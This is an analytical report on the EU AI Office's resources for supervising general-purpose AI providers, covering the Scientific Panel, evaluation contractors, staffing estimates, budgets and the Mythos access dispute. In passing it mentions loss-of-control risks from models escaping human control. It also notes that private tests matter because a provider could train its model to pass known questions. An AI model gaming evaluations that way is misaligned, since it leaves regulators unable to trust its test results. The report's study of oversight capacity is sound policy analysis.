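Signing the Code changes what the Office checks, but not a company's legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission will concentrate on whether signatories follow the Code. If a company had not fully implemented every commitment immediately after signing, the Office would treat it as acting in good faith and work with it. The Office also chairs a joint taskforce of signatories to apply the Code consistently. When the Commission confirmed the Code in August 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

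A provider that does not sign the Code has to report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Office knows less about how the provider works. Christoph argues that visibly treating signatories and non-signatories differently would give companies a reason to sign.

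That incentive depends on the Office having enough staff. Signatories describe their risk management under the same headings, so an employee who has read one Model Report can read the next more quickly. Meta can choose its own methods, and the Office's staff must then work out whether they are as good as the Code's. Supervising Meta more closely is therefore more work for the Office, and if its evaluators are too busy, Meta loses very little by staying outside the Code. Signatories would notice, and the European Commission allows them to withdraw at any time.

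## What technical help does the Office get from outside?

The AI Office gets most of its outside technical help from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, and from research organisations working under a €9.08 million tender. Neither was available when the GPAI obligations began on 2 August 2025. The contractors started work around January 2026, and the Commission appointed the Panel that June. These experts can design tests, run them and advise on the results, but the Office's own staff have to decide what to test and defend the findings if a provider disputes them.

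### The Scientific Panel

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), Article 68 of the AI Act tasks the Panel with advising the Office on which models pose systemic risk, helping it develop evaluation methods and warning it about dangerous models. National authorities can ask for the Panel's support, and the Commission can appoint individual members to evaluate a model.

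The Commission took nearly 15 months to set up the Panel. It adopted the rules on 7 March 2025, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454*, and opened the search on 16 June with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). Applications closed on 14 September, six weeks after the GPAI obligations began. The Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), ten months after the obligations began and two months before the enforcement powers did. The Panel held its first meeting by the end of July.

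Choosing the Panel's experts took eight and a half months from the deadline, no faster than assembling the Office's first group of technology specialists. The membership rules may explain part of the delay. If there are suitable applicants, the Panel must have between one and three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area. Those countries must supply at least four-fifths of the members, and the Commission must also aim for gender balance.

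The Panel still gives the Office access to people it would struggle to employ. On the European Commission's list, 11 of the 60 members are nationals of countries outside the EU and the EEA, one short of the maximum. They include Yoshua Bengio, who also helped draft the Code of Practice. Other members are Europeans who live elsewhere and did not have to move to Brussels. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and two other members work at one research centre at the University of Cambridge, and two more used to work there. One member in twelve therefore has a link to that centre, which suggests that the field is small.

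### From an alert to an evaluation

The Panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the Office about a model. Members can issue one if they suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a systemic-risk model. Under the European Commission's rules, an alert goes through these steps:

1. A simple majority of the members votes for it, which means at least 31 of the 60.
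2. The Panel sends the Office its reasons and evidence through a secure interface.
3. The Office has two weeks to choose between closing the alert and using its powers to request information, evaluate the model or demand changes. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the Office can ask for more information first.
4. If the Office decides to act, it informs the AI Board before it starts.
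5. A rapporteur, the member who leads a task, and two other members then advise the Commission on the measures.

An alert from the Panel can lead straight to an evaluation, or the Office can close it. Either way, Office staff have two weeks to assess a technical warning that at least 31 experts have endorsed. The Panel's main power, to issue alerts, therefore adds to the technical staff's work, even when the warning is useful.

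The experts also depend on the Office for evidence. If a rapporteur wants to see a provider's internal documents, at least 20 members must authorise the request, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. Only the rapporteur and the two contributors may see the documents. Without such a request, the Panel will have to base an alert largely on published research, press reports and its members' own experiments.

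### Part-time experts with other jobs

Most members work in academia, and the rules do not specify how many days a year they must work for the Panel. In its *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), the European Commission expected them to attend meetings "systematically", prepare for them and comment on documents. They must put "the necessary effort" into assigned tasks. Unlike an employee of the Office, a professor with students and a laboratory usually cannot spend three months on one model.

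The Commission reimburses members' travel but pays them only when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task that the Office has requested. They therefore receive no fee for attending meetings or for preparing an alert on their own initiative. Some will no doubt prepare alerts anyway, just as researchers review each other's papers without pay. But writing an alert that could take a leading model off the market is much more work than reviewing a paper, and members have a financial incentive to do requested tasks instead.

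The Panel's capacity is also limited. A task normally occupies three members, so the 60 members could handle 20 tasks at once if everyone were available and nobody had more than one. Those 20 would include requests from national authorities in 27 member states. If the Commission appoints a member to test a model, it has to consider whether that would compromise the member's current work for the Panel, and may have to give the task to someone else.

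Conflict-of-interest rules bar members, throughout their two-year term, from working for a provider of AI systems or GPAI models, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The rules are more lenient about past ties, but members must publish a declaration of their jobs, consultancy and research funding over the previous five years, along with their current investments. The Commission can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules.

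This is a sensible compromise, because banning everyone who has ever worked for an AI company would deprive the Panel of inside knowledge. But the rule on current employment excludes most engineers who build AI products for a living, whatever their specialty, and so leaves a Panel made up mostly of academics.

The Panel made its first practical contribution in October 2026. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, it suggested questions for the Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the members first met in person on 23 November. They were still discussing the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

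Suggesting questions is a good use of the Panel, because an expert can improve an information request in a few hours. Evaluation methods take much longer to develop, and the Panel's members had not decided which to work on first almost six months after their appointment.

### The €9 million tender

In 2025 the Office also invited outside organisations to bid for technical work on the risks of GPAI models. According to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, bids were due by 25 August, and the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which also pays for the Office's contract agents. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* gives the exact value as €9,080,000 and lists six lots:

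- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
- cyber offence
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- sociotechnical risks, such as damage to democratic processes
- software and cloud support for testing AI agents

For each of the five risk areas, the contractors hold workshops with the Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes serious. They turn those scenarios into tests, add suitable public tests and write a standard procedure for assessing the results. They also brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and techniques. Under the Commission's tender notice, the Office can order more complex work, including uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help.

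The new tests have to remain private to the Commission. This makes them more reliable, because a provider that knew the questions could train its model to pass. It also means outsiders have little chance of judging whether the tests are any good.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the CBRN lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2 February 2026) lists as partners SecureBio, which assesses biological threats, and SaferAI, which works on risk modelling. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, where it tries to make models misbehave.

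The sociotechnical lot went to the consultancy Technopolis Group, which had already helped the Office prepare the Code of Practice. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The project began in January 2026 and runs until the end of 2028.

Some of this work could be ready quickly because the contractors can build on existing work. SecureBio (2026) plans to integrate established tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's framework. It will also write new tests for threats that existing ones miss, and measure how experts perform so that the Office can compare models with them. But none of the three organisations announced a date for a first evaluation, and they had only about half a year before the Office's enforcement powers began.

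The budget is small once it is divided among the lots. Spread evenly over six lots and three years, it comes to about €500,000 a year for each lot. That would cover the gross pay of roughly seven contract-agent engineers like the one in the earlier example, if nothing went to overheads or computing. On the CBRN lot, six organisations share this amount. Contractors can pay their own researchers more than the EU scale allows, but each higher salary takes up a larger part of the budget.

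Buying tests from outside is a normal part of this work, even for a body with strong technical staff such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Contracts Finder (2025), the British government's procurement site, records a £2.3 million contract for a fund to "massively increase" the institute's collection of outside evaluations. The contract ran for just over five months from October 2024 and was worth about €2.8 million at the time, almost as much as the Office's tender provides in an average year.

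### The Joint Research Centre, ENISA and foreign institutes

Other public bodies have a smaller part in GPAI oversight. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, runs the Panel's secretariat together with the Office. The secretariat checks that members follow the rules and have no conflicts of interest, and it processes requests from national authorities. This saves the Office some administrative work but does not make up for its lack of specialists.

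ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a permanent role in the Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed on the same day as the Panel. The Forum advises on the whole AI Act and includes companies and civil-society groups. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that at the Forum's November 2026 meeting, members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for future advice. ENISA's knowledge would be more useful to the Office in a case about whether a provider protects its model weights from theft, but its Forum role does not give the Office any ENISA staff for such a case.

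An international network connects the Office with national AI institutes, including the British and American ones, but has no formal role in enforcing the AI Act. Uuk reported that in autumn 2026 Virkkunen was still calling for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations, which suggests that the network had not yet done much to reduce the Office's workload. The EU also backs a proposal by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

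Even close cooperation would have limits. The British institute tests models largely with the companies' consent, and companies might be less willing to cooperate if its results led to European fines. The Office could still use the institute's warnings to decide what to investigate, but to fine a provider, the Commission would need evidence that it could put in its own case file.

### What the Office cannot outsource

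The case for outside help is strongest when the Office needs a rare skill only occasionally. A virologist essential to one investigation may have little to do in the next if it is about cyberattacks. Contractors can also start sooner than employees. The sociotechnical project began less than five months after the deadline for bids, faster than the Office hired its first technology specialists.

A contractor tests only what the Office asks it to. The Office's staff must choose the model and the risk to test, specify the level of access, and state in advance which results would cause concern. If the test is too easy, even a competent contractor will truthfully report that the model appears safe.

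The Office's staff must then check the contractor's findings. Suppose a contractor reports that a model gave no useful help in 95 of 100 attempts at a dangerous laboratory task. The provider may dispute the other five results, while a sceptical engineer would ask whether the safety filter was on during the 95. The Office needs such an engineer on its own staff, because the contractor is a poor judge of its own methods.

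Defending the result is even harder. The provider has a right of access to the file, so its outside experts may see the Office's private test. Even if they keep it secret, the Office might hesitate to reuse it on that company's next model. It would then need a new test, and staff who know enough to order one. The contractor can help answer technical objections, but the Commission has to defend its decision in court.

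Independence is another problem, because the same few organisations tend to appear in several roles. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological tests from the US government. Adam Gleave sits on the Scientific Panel, which advises the Office on evaluation methods, and co-founded FAR.AI, which sells evaluations to the Office. The Panel's ban on commercial ties covers AI providers, not the Office's contractors. But the Commission must consider possible conflicts when it assigns tasks, so it can keep Gleave from reviewing FAR.AI's work. The field is so small that each such exclusion leaves noticeably fewer qualified people.

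The Office's new Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate, could do much of the checking of contractors' conclusions, and his research background prepares him well for it. But the European Commission says his role covers innovation and adoption as well as testing and evaluation, so he can't spend all his time supervising providers. Five risk areas are also too many for one person to check in detail.

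The Commission's list of Panel members, updated on 5 November 2026, still included Abate. The list may be out of date. If he is still both a Panel member and the Office's adviser, he does not appear to be breaking the independence rules, which concern ties to AI providers. But the Panel would be a better check on the Office's scientific judgement if the Office's own adviser were not a member.

In November 2026, the civil-society groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell. They argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those claims, such as those about test results and computing power. The tender should help with test results, but none of its six lots covers measuring the computing power used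 in training. The Commission did seek that expertise when it chose the Panel. An outside expert can explain how to check a provider's figure, but the Office has to obtain the records behind it.

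## How many staff does the job need, and who pays for them?

There is no agreed figure for how many people the AI Office needs. Published figures range from 38 extra posts to a total of more than 200 staff, mostly because they cover different work. Overseeing 25 providers of GPAI models would take about 60 people by a simple workload estimate, or about 40 if the Office concentrates on the five most capable developers. At the end of July 2026 it had roughly 55 people on this work, assuming that half of the Regulation and Compliance unit worked on models. The EU's general budget pays for these staff, whereas the largest online platforms pay a fee to cover their own supervision.

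### What the published figures cover

| Date | Figure | What it covers | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | About 80 extra staff | The whole AI Act | A Commission promise, made before the law was final |
| December 2024 | More than 200 in total | AI Safety plus Regulation and Compliance, by the end of 2025 | Comparison with other teams |
| November 2025 | 53 extra staff | AI systems under the Omnibus, and a regulatory sandbox | The Commission's estimate for new tasks |
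| May 2026 | At least 160 in total | GPAI supervision, by 2030 | Pour Demain's view that planned staffing is inadequate |
| July 2026 | 38 extra staff | "New enforcement tasks" | The Commission's request for the 2027 budget |

The Commission promised the 80 extra staff before it could know how many providers the rules would cover, or that the Omnibus would add to the Office's work. Voss thought 80 would be too few, though he would have accepted them as a start.

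Voss based his own target of more than 200 people mainly on comparisons. Virkkunen had promised 200 staff by the end of 2025 for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act (DSA), and Voss wanted the same ambition for AI. He also pointed to the British institute, which by his count had over 150 staff and no law to implement. Such comparisons show what governments are willing to pay for, but not how much work there is. The Commission has since raised its target for the DSA team to 270, so the same reasoning would now lead to a higher target for AI even if the work of supervising AI providers had not changed. Seven months after Voss's deadline, the two units had 72 people, little more than a third of what he wanted.

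Pour Demain's figure is more useful here because it covers only GPAI supervision. Christoph reports that the think tank found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030. He does not explain how many providers, models or investigations these staff would handle. To grow from about 55 people to 160, the Office would have to add about two and a half a month between August 2026 and January 2030, as well as replacing those who leave. The whole Office has grown by just over three people a month since May 2024, so the target is realistic only if most new recruits work on models.

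The AI Office planned to have about 160 staff by the end of 2025, but that figure covered all six of its units, so the Office would have fallen far short of this recommendation.

*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Office wanted the 53 posts in order to centralise enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox. These staff would mostly supervise AI systems and add little to the Office's capacity to test the underlying models.

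The purpose of the 38 posts is less clear. According to Soares, the Commission wants them so that the Office can "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks", which could mean GPAI models, the Omnibus work or both. The Commission may have planned to fill the 53 Omnibus posts with 38 new recruits and 15 existing staff. In that case, the Office would gain nobody for model oversight and might lose people to the new tasks. The July 2026 call for about 40 contract agents is a more hopeful sign. Most of those jobs are in the two units that oversee models, though not everyone hired will work on models.

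### The British institute and the platform team

| Team | Staff | Date | Enforces a law? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, about 90 of them technical | August 2025 | No | The British government |
| The Commission's DSA team | 270 full-time posts needed | 2027 | Yes | Large platforms, through a fee |
| AI Office, the two units on GPAI | 72 | July 2026 | Yes | The EU budget |

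The British institute is the better comparison for technical staff. Transformer reported that about 90 of the institute's 250 people were technical in August 2025. Almost a year later, the AI Safety unit had 38 people in total. Even if all 38 had technical backgrounds, the institute had more than twice as many technical staff. Agence Europe reported only that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, so the ratio could be above four to one.

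The institute also grew faster. If Voss's figure for December 2024 was right, the institute added roughly 100 people in eight months, while the AI Office added about 40 between that December and the following autumn. Money probably helped. Transformer, citing the Centre for Future Generations, put the institute's initial funding at £100 million ($135 million) and the AI Office's at €46.5 million ($55 million). Transformer did not state how many years either sum covered, so the comparison is rough.

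None of this proves that the AI Office needs 90 technical staff. Risto Uuk found it hard to understand why the Office was less ambitious, but he also noted that many people at the institute may work only on advanced models, not on regulation. A regulator needs only enough people to check its providers and bring cases, while a research institute always has more to study. Still, if the British government employs 90 technical people mainly to understand advanced AI, a team of 21 to 38 will struggle to do the same and also produce evidence that stands up in court. Published research and outside contractors can make up only part of the difference.

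The DSA team is a better guide to the size of an enforcement body. The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount of external* (2026) estimates that the team will need 270 full-time equivalents in 2027, counting two half-time employees as one. The team supervises 23 online platforms and two search engines, so this is 10.8 full-time equivalents per service. The staff include case handlers and risk experts, as well as people who run databases, recruit staff, support the board of national regulators and administer the fee.

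The chairs who wrote the Code of Practice's safety chapter expected 5 to 15 providers of systemic-risk models. At 10.8 staff per provider, the AI Office would need 54 to 162 people. It now has about the lower number. Pour Demain recommended almost exactly the higher one, which looks reasonable for 15 providers but generous for five.

The ratio could be too low for AI models. National regulators share some of the DSA work, but the AI Office alone is responsible for GPAI providers. Some companies also run several large platforms, so the DSA team has more than 10.8 people per company. On the other hand, some DSA staff work in national capitals or outside the EU to watch for risks on particular platforms, which is less relevant to testing a model in a laboratory.

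### A workload estimate

If the Office supervises 25 providers (the 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, plus xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba), its 55 people amount to 2.2 per provider, about a fifth of the DSA team's ratio. The true number of providers is probably higher, given how many models meet the computing threshold. If all 55 people worked on only five developers, there would be 11 for each, slightly more than the DSA team has for each large platform.

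An average treats every provider alike, although a company with a systemic-risk model takes far more work than one without. Suppose instead that ten of the 25 have such a model, the middle of the range the chairs expected. The other assumptions are:

- **Working time:** each employee has 200 days a year for this work, after holidays, training and illness.
- **Ordinary providers:** each takes 50 days a year, for checks on its technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data.
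- **Systemic-risk providers:** each takes 600 days a year. Four technical specialists and a lawyer spend ten days on each of two Model Reports or updates, which makes 100 days. Testing one model in four risk areas takes 320 days, with two specialists working for 40 days on each area. Meetings, incident reports and legal follow-up take the other 180.
- **Investigations:** each occupies five people for a year, three of them technical, as in the earlier worked example.
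- **Shared work:** management, guidance, supervision of contractors and contact with the Scientific Panel add a quarter to the total.

With three investigations under way, overseeing the 15 ordinary providers takes 750 working days, overseeing the ten systemic-risk providers takes 6,000, and the investigations take 3,000. That makes 9,750 days, or the work of almost 49 people. Adding the extra 25% brings the number of staff to 61.

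| | All 25 providers | Five developers first | A busier year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk providers examined in full | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Systemic-risk providers whose reports the Office only reads | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Ordinary providers checked | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Investigations | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Staff needed | 61 | 41 | 91 |
| Technical staff among them | 29 | 21 | 45 |

On these assumptions, the Office is about six people short of what it needs to supervise everyone, but has 14 to spare if it puts the leading developers first. In a busier year it would be 36 short. It could cover the shortage of six by starting one fewer investigation, which would free just over six people, counting the shared work.

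The number of technical staff is a tighter limit. Concentrating on five developers takes 21 technical people, and the AI Safety unit appeared to have at least that many in June 2026. Supervising all developers takes 29, which the unit may or may not have. In a busier year, the Office would need 45, more than the unit's entire staff, and hiring more lawyers would not fill that gap.

The staffing estimate depends most on how much testing the Office does itself. If it tested two models from each of 15 systemic-risk providers in a busy year, it would need 121 people instead of 91. If contractors did half of the testing in the first scenario, the Office would need 51 people instead of 61, and 21 technical staff instead of 29. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because supervising contractors also takes time. The Office's €9.08 million tender could pay for some of this work, but not for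 a large permanent testing team.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that limited resources should go to the few providers developing the most capable models, and suggested cyber risks as a possible place to start. She also warned against ignoring biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot". Her advice makes sense for systemic risk, since new dangers are most likely to appear first in the most capable models.

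Concentration works less well for the other duties. The copyright rules apply to every provider, and smaller companies can infringe copyright too. In the concentrated scenario, nobody routinely checks the 15 ordinary providers, and they would soon notice. The Office also has to keep reading the reports of the less advanced systemic-risk providers, because one of them could release a model that catches up with the leaders. Even so, concentration is the better choice while evaluators are scarce, provided the Office follows up complaints about the other providers.

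The 41 people in that scenario do no Omnibus work. If the Office had to fill the 53 Omnibus posts from its current staff, its two main enforcement units would have hardly anyone left to oversee models. What the new recruits work on matters as much as whether the Office gets them. If all 38 new posts went to GPAI oversight, the total would rise from 55 to 93, which would be enough for the busier year if at least 45 of the 93 were technical.

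### The 38 posts in the 2027 budget

The EU pays the Office's officials from the Commission's administrative budget and its contract agents from the Digital Europe Programme. The contract agents include most of the Office's technology specialists.

The posts would cost little by EU standards. The European Commission's document on the DSA fee gives average costs for 2027 of €135,293 for a contract agent and €249,969 for an official or temporary agent, including office space, IT and social contributions. At those rates, 38 contract agents would cost €5.1 million a year and 38 officials €9.5 million. Pour Demain's 160 people would cost €21.6 million as contract agents and €40 million as officials.

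The 38 posts were only a proposal for the 2027 budget, which the Council and Parliament still had to approve. Some news reports in July wrongly described the 38 people as already joining the Office.

In its position of 4 September, the Council accepted the staffing plans that the Commission had proposed for the EU institutions (Council of the European Union, *Draft general budget of the European Union for the financial year 2027*, 2026). These plans list permanent and temporary posts but not contract agents. If the 38 posts are permanent or temporary, the decision favoured the Office. But the Council also wanted to cut €55 million from Digital Europe, more than ten times the annual cost of 38 contract agents. It wanted to freeze the administrative support lines of most programmes, although that freeze targeted costs other than salaries.

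*The European Union's budget for 2027* (2026), from Parliament's research service, EPRS, reports that the Budgets Committee voted in October to reverse all the Council's cuts and add money for its own priorities. Meanwhile, the Commission lowered its draft budget by €365 million.

The two sides reached agreement on 11 November. EPRS's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026) puts the final commitments, the amount the EU can pledge to spend, at €199.7 billion. That is slightly more than the Commission's lowered draft, so the agreement reversed the Council's €1 billion cut overall. The main increases EPRS lists went to areas such as humanitarian aid, research and border management, and none was specifically for the AI Office or Digital Europe.

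The agreement restored the administrative money for research programmes. According to the Council of the European Union's *Joint text on the general budget of the European Union* (2026), the Council had cut one such line for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, from €89.7 million to €77.4 million. The final budget restored the full €89.7 million. If the negotiators treated Digital Europe the same way, the final budget includes the money for new contract agents.

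Parliament gave the 2027 budget its final approval on 25 November by 406 votes to 184, with 69 abstentions (The Brussels Times, *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus*, 2026). The budget probably has room for the 38 posts, since the Council accepted the staffing plans and the final budget does not include the overall cut it wanted. But the vote does not confirm that the AI Office will get all of the posts, or that they will go to model oversight. The Commission still has to assign them and recruit people during 2027.

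Funding after 2027 is uncertain. The EU's current long-term budget ends that year, and anyone hired in 2027 will still need a salary in 2028. According to heise online's *Commission calls for 2.500 additional ICT specialists for the EU*, the Commission has requested 2,500 additional staff in its budget proposal for 2028 to 2034 and named AI among the areas where the institutions lack experts. Pour Demain's 105 extra people would be about 4% of that total. But the AI Office would have to compete for the new staff with cybersecurity and other digital work, and the Council prefers "stable staffing levels" for the EU administration.

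### Could AI companies pay for their own supervision?

The platforms that the DSA team supervises pay for it, so it does not compete for money in the same way. Article 43 of the DSA lets the European Commission charge them an annual fee to fund supervision under that law. The Commission estimates the cost for 2027 at €58.5 million, of which €40.4 million is for staff. The rest includes €8.3 million for databases and IT, €5.5 million for training and monitoring contracts, and €3.5 million for outside experts. By comparison, the AI Office's tender for technical help averages about €3 million a year.

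The AI Act has no equivalent fee for GPAI providers. The Commission could not introduce one through guidelines or the Code of Practice, so the EU would have to change the law. The Commission also can't use the platform fee to pay AI Office staff, even when they supervise a company that pays the fee, because that money covers only work under the DSA.

Neither recovered enforcement costs nor fines would finance a permanent team. Under the Omnibus, the Office can recover enforcement costs from companies that broke the rules on AI systems, but it has to pay its investigators first and gets nothing back if the company is cleared. EPRS notes that a change to the 2026 budget added fines and penalties to the EU's revenue, which finances the budget as a whole. If the Commission fined an AI company €120 million, the AI Office could not simply spend that money on evaluators.

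AI companies could easily afford a fee. If ten providers of systemic-risk models split the cost of 160 contract agents equally, each would pay about €2.2 million a year, not counting computing and outside experts. The DSA fee averages about €2.3 million per service before deductions. By comparison, Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet alone would exceed €9 billion. A fair fee would still have to depend on company size, because €2.2 million is a much larger burden for a young European company than for Google.

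The main argument for a fee is that it would make funding more reliable. The AI Office's workload grows when companies release more models, but its budget depends on annual negotiations in which it competes with all other EU spending. A fee would let the Commission estimate the work each year and charge for it.

The main objection is political, because most of the companies paying would be American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, according to Soares. A new charge on American AI developers would probably get a similar response and, unlike with a fine, companies that had done nothing wrong would also have to pay it.

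A fee would not solve the hiring problem. In 2025 the Commission collected €15.7 million more from platforms than it spent on supervising them under the Digital Services Act. It attributed the surplus partly to lower operating costs and partly to new staff arriving later than planned. The AI Office recruits under the same staff rules, for jobs that are often harder to fill.

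## Was the Office ready when the obligations began in August 2025?

When the obligations for general-purpose AI began on 2 August 2025, the AI Office had published the main documents that providers needed, the last of them only nine days earlier. It had no head of AI Safety, no scientific adviser, no Scientific Panel and no power to make a provider answer a question. For the next year it relied on companies' agreement to supervise them. This limited the EU in spring 2026, when it spent weeks asking the American company Anthropic for access to a model with exceptional hacking abilities but could not require the company to give it.

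### What was in place on 2 August 2025

| Item | Date | Days from 2 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice | 10 July 2025 | 23 before |
| Guidelines on who has to comply | 18 July 2025 | 15 before |
| Template for training-data summaries | 24 July 2025 | 9 before |
| Head of AI Safety | 19 December 2025 (appointment reported) | 139 after |
| Outside contractors | Around January 2026 | About 150 after |
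| Scientific Panel | 1 June 2026 | 303 after |
| Lead Scientific Adviser | 30 July 2026 | 362 after |
| Powers to demand information and access, and to impose fines | 2 August 2026 | 365 after |

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced the Code on 10 July. In its FAQ, the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August. This gave them three weeks to study the Code's three chapters, and they had to decide before the Commission had formally confirmed that the Code was an adequate way to show compliance.

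The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) followed eight days later. They address whether the rules apply to a given company. For example, a business that modifies somebody else's model may become a provider if the changes are significant, but not if they are minor. Companies that had modified a model had 15 days to determine whether they were providers before the obligations began.

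The European Commission published the template last, nine days before the obligations began, in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Providers use the six-page form to state where their training data came from, including scraped websites, users' own data and synthetic data. Nine days is very little time to fill it in for a model trained on much of the public web. The short notice did limited harm, because providers of models already on the market had until August 2027 and the Commission could not fine anyone for a year.

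Providers also needed a way to send documents to the Office. In August 2025 they were to notify it of systemic-risk models by e-mail, according to *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, a copy of the Commission's guidance page on the website of SCAI, Sorbonne University's AI centre. E-mail is adequate for a notification but poorly suited to an unredacted report on how a model's safeguards work. The Commission has since moved submissions to EU SEND, a platform that protects the confidentiality of files.

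The Scientific Panel formally started on 2 August, as DLA Piper's *Latest wave of obligations under the EU AI Act take effect* (2025) noted, but it had no members yet. Companies had late but usable instructions, while the Office lacked most of the people and bodies that were supposed to help it judge the results.

### A year of supervision by agreement

Providers' duties were legally binding from the first day, including the duty to notify the Office of a systemic-risk model. For most other contact, the Office depended on providers' goodwill. In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission said it expected providers to "informally collaborate with the AI Office's technical staff".

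Until August 2026, a provider could refuse to hand over a document without risking a fine. It still had a reason to cooperate, because the Office would be able to demand the same document from then on and would probably remember which providers had been uncooperative.

The Commission's page lists five kinds of submission:

- notifications of systemic-risk models
- requests to reassess whether a model still belongs in that category
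- reports of serious incidents
- the safety frameworks and Model Reports that the Code requires
- explanations from companies outside the Code of how they intend to comply

The European Commission says that during the year the Office received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, to improve how providers assess and reduce systemic risks. The dialogues with Anthropic were regular technical meetings from August 2025, according to a Commission spokesperson in ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic's Mythos*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers before the Office, called the approach "very cooperative".

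It is hard to say what all this achieved, because the Commission does not appear to have published how many notifications or Model Reports it received, how many its staff reviewed, or what any provider changed afterwards. Much of the content has to stay confidential, but publishing the counts would not reveal trade secrets. What the Office did publish during the year was mostly guidance for companies, so outsiders had almost no information about whether providers were following it.

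The training-data summary is the exception, because the Act requires providers to publish it. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary available by 12 January 2026 and found five. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the template came out.

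Some companies may have argued that they had until 2027 to comply because an updated model was only a new version of an old one. This excuse is unlikely to cover all of them.

Publishing a summary is one of the easiest duties to check. Anyone can see that a web page is missing without testing a model or understanding virology, and three outside researchers did so without any legal powers. A shortage of evaluators therefore can't explain why the summaries were missing five months after the duty began. The Office may have complained privately, but it could not order anyone to publish.

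Judging the quality of a summary is harder. Blankvoort and colleagues point out that neither the guidelines nor the explanatory notice describes how to do it. They built their own framework of 242 checks, which the Office could also use. They also worried that the Office might treat the summaries as a low priority and assign few staff to them.

### Who got access to Mythos

Anthropic introduced Mythos on 7 April 2026. The model could find and exploit software weaknesses better than most human experts, so the company did not release it to the public but gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to let them repair their systems before other models matched its abilities. Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia and Google were among the first to get access.

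PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns* reported that EU officials met Anthropic on 15 April. By 11 May there had been four or five meetings, but the EU still had no access to the model, according to Schaefer's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (2026). OpenAI was offering the Commission its own new cybersecurity model. In *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, LaCasse describes this as OpenAI positioning itself as the alternative to Anthropic, which seems right.

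Commission officials then met Anthropic in San Francisco at the end of May. That weekend the company told the Commission that it would admit ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to Glasswing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). It did not extend the offer to the AI Office, which supervises Anthropic.

Anthropic had offered access to its Mythos model, but the EU side had to make secure arrangements before it could test the model, Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. The talks also covered how much Anthropic could see of EU systems while European officials used the model, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*.

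On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access to its two most powerful models after the US Department of Commerce issued an order on national security grounds (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut*, 2026). Virkkunen responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk".

The department had lifted the controls by 7 July, when Euronews reported that ENISA had gained restricted access. The Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing the model until 10 September (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026). The July report may have referred to the agreement in principle, or to an earlier version of the model. Even in September, ENISA lacked the latest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

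| Who | Model | Offer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos | By early June 2026 | Allowed to test it by early June |
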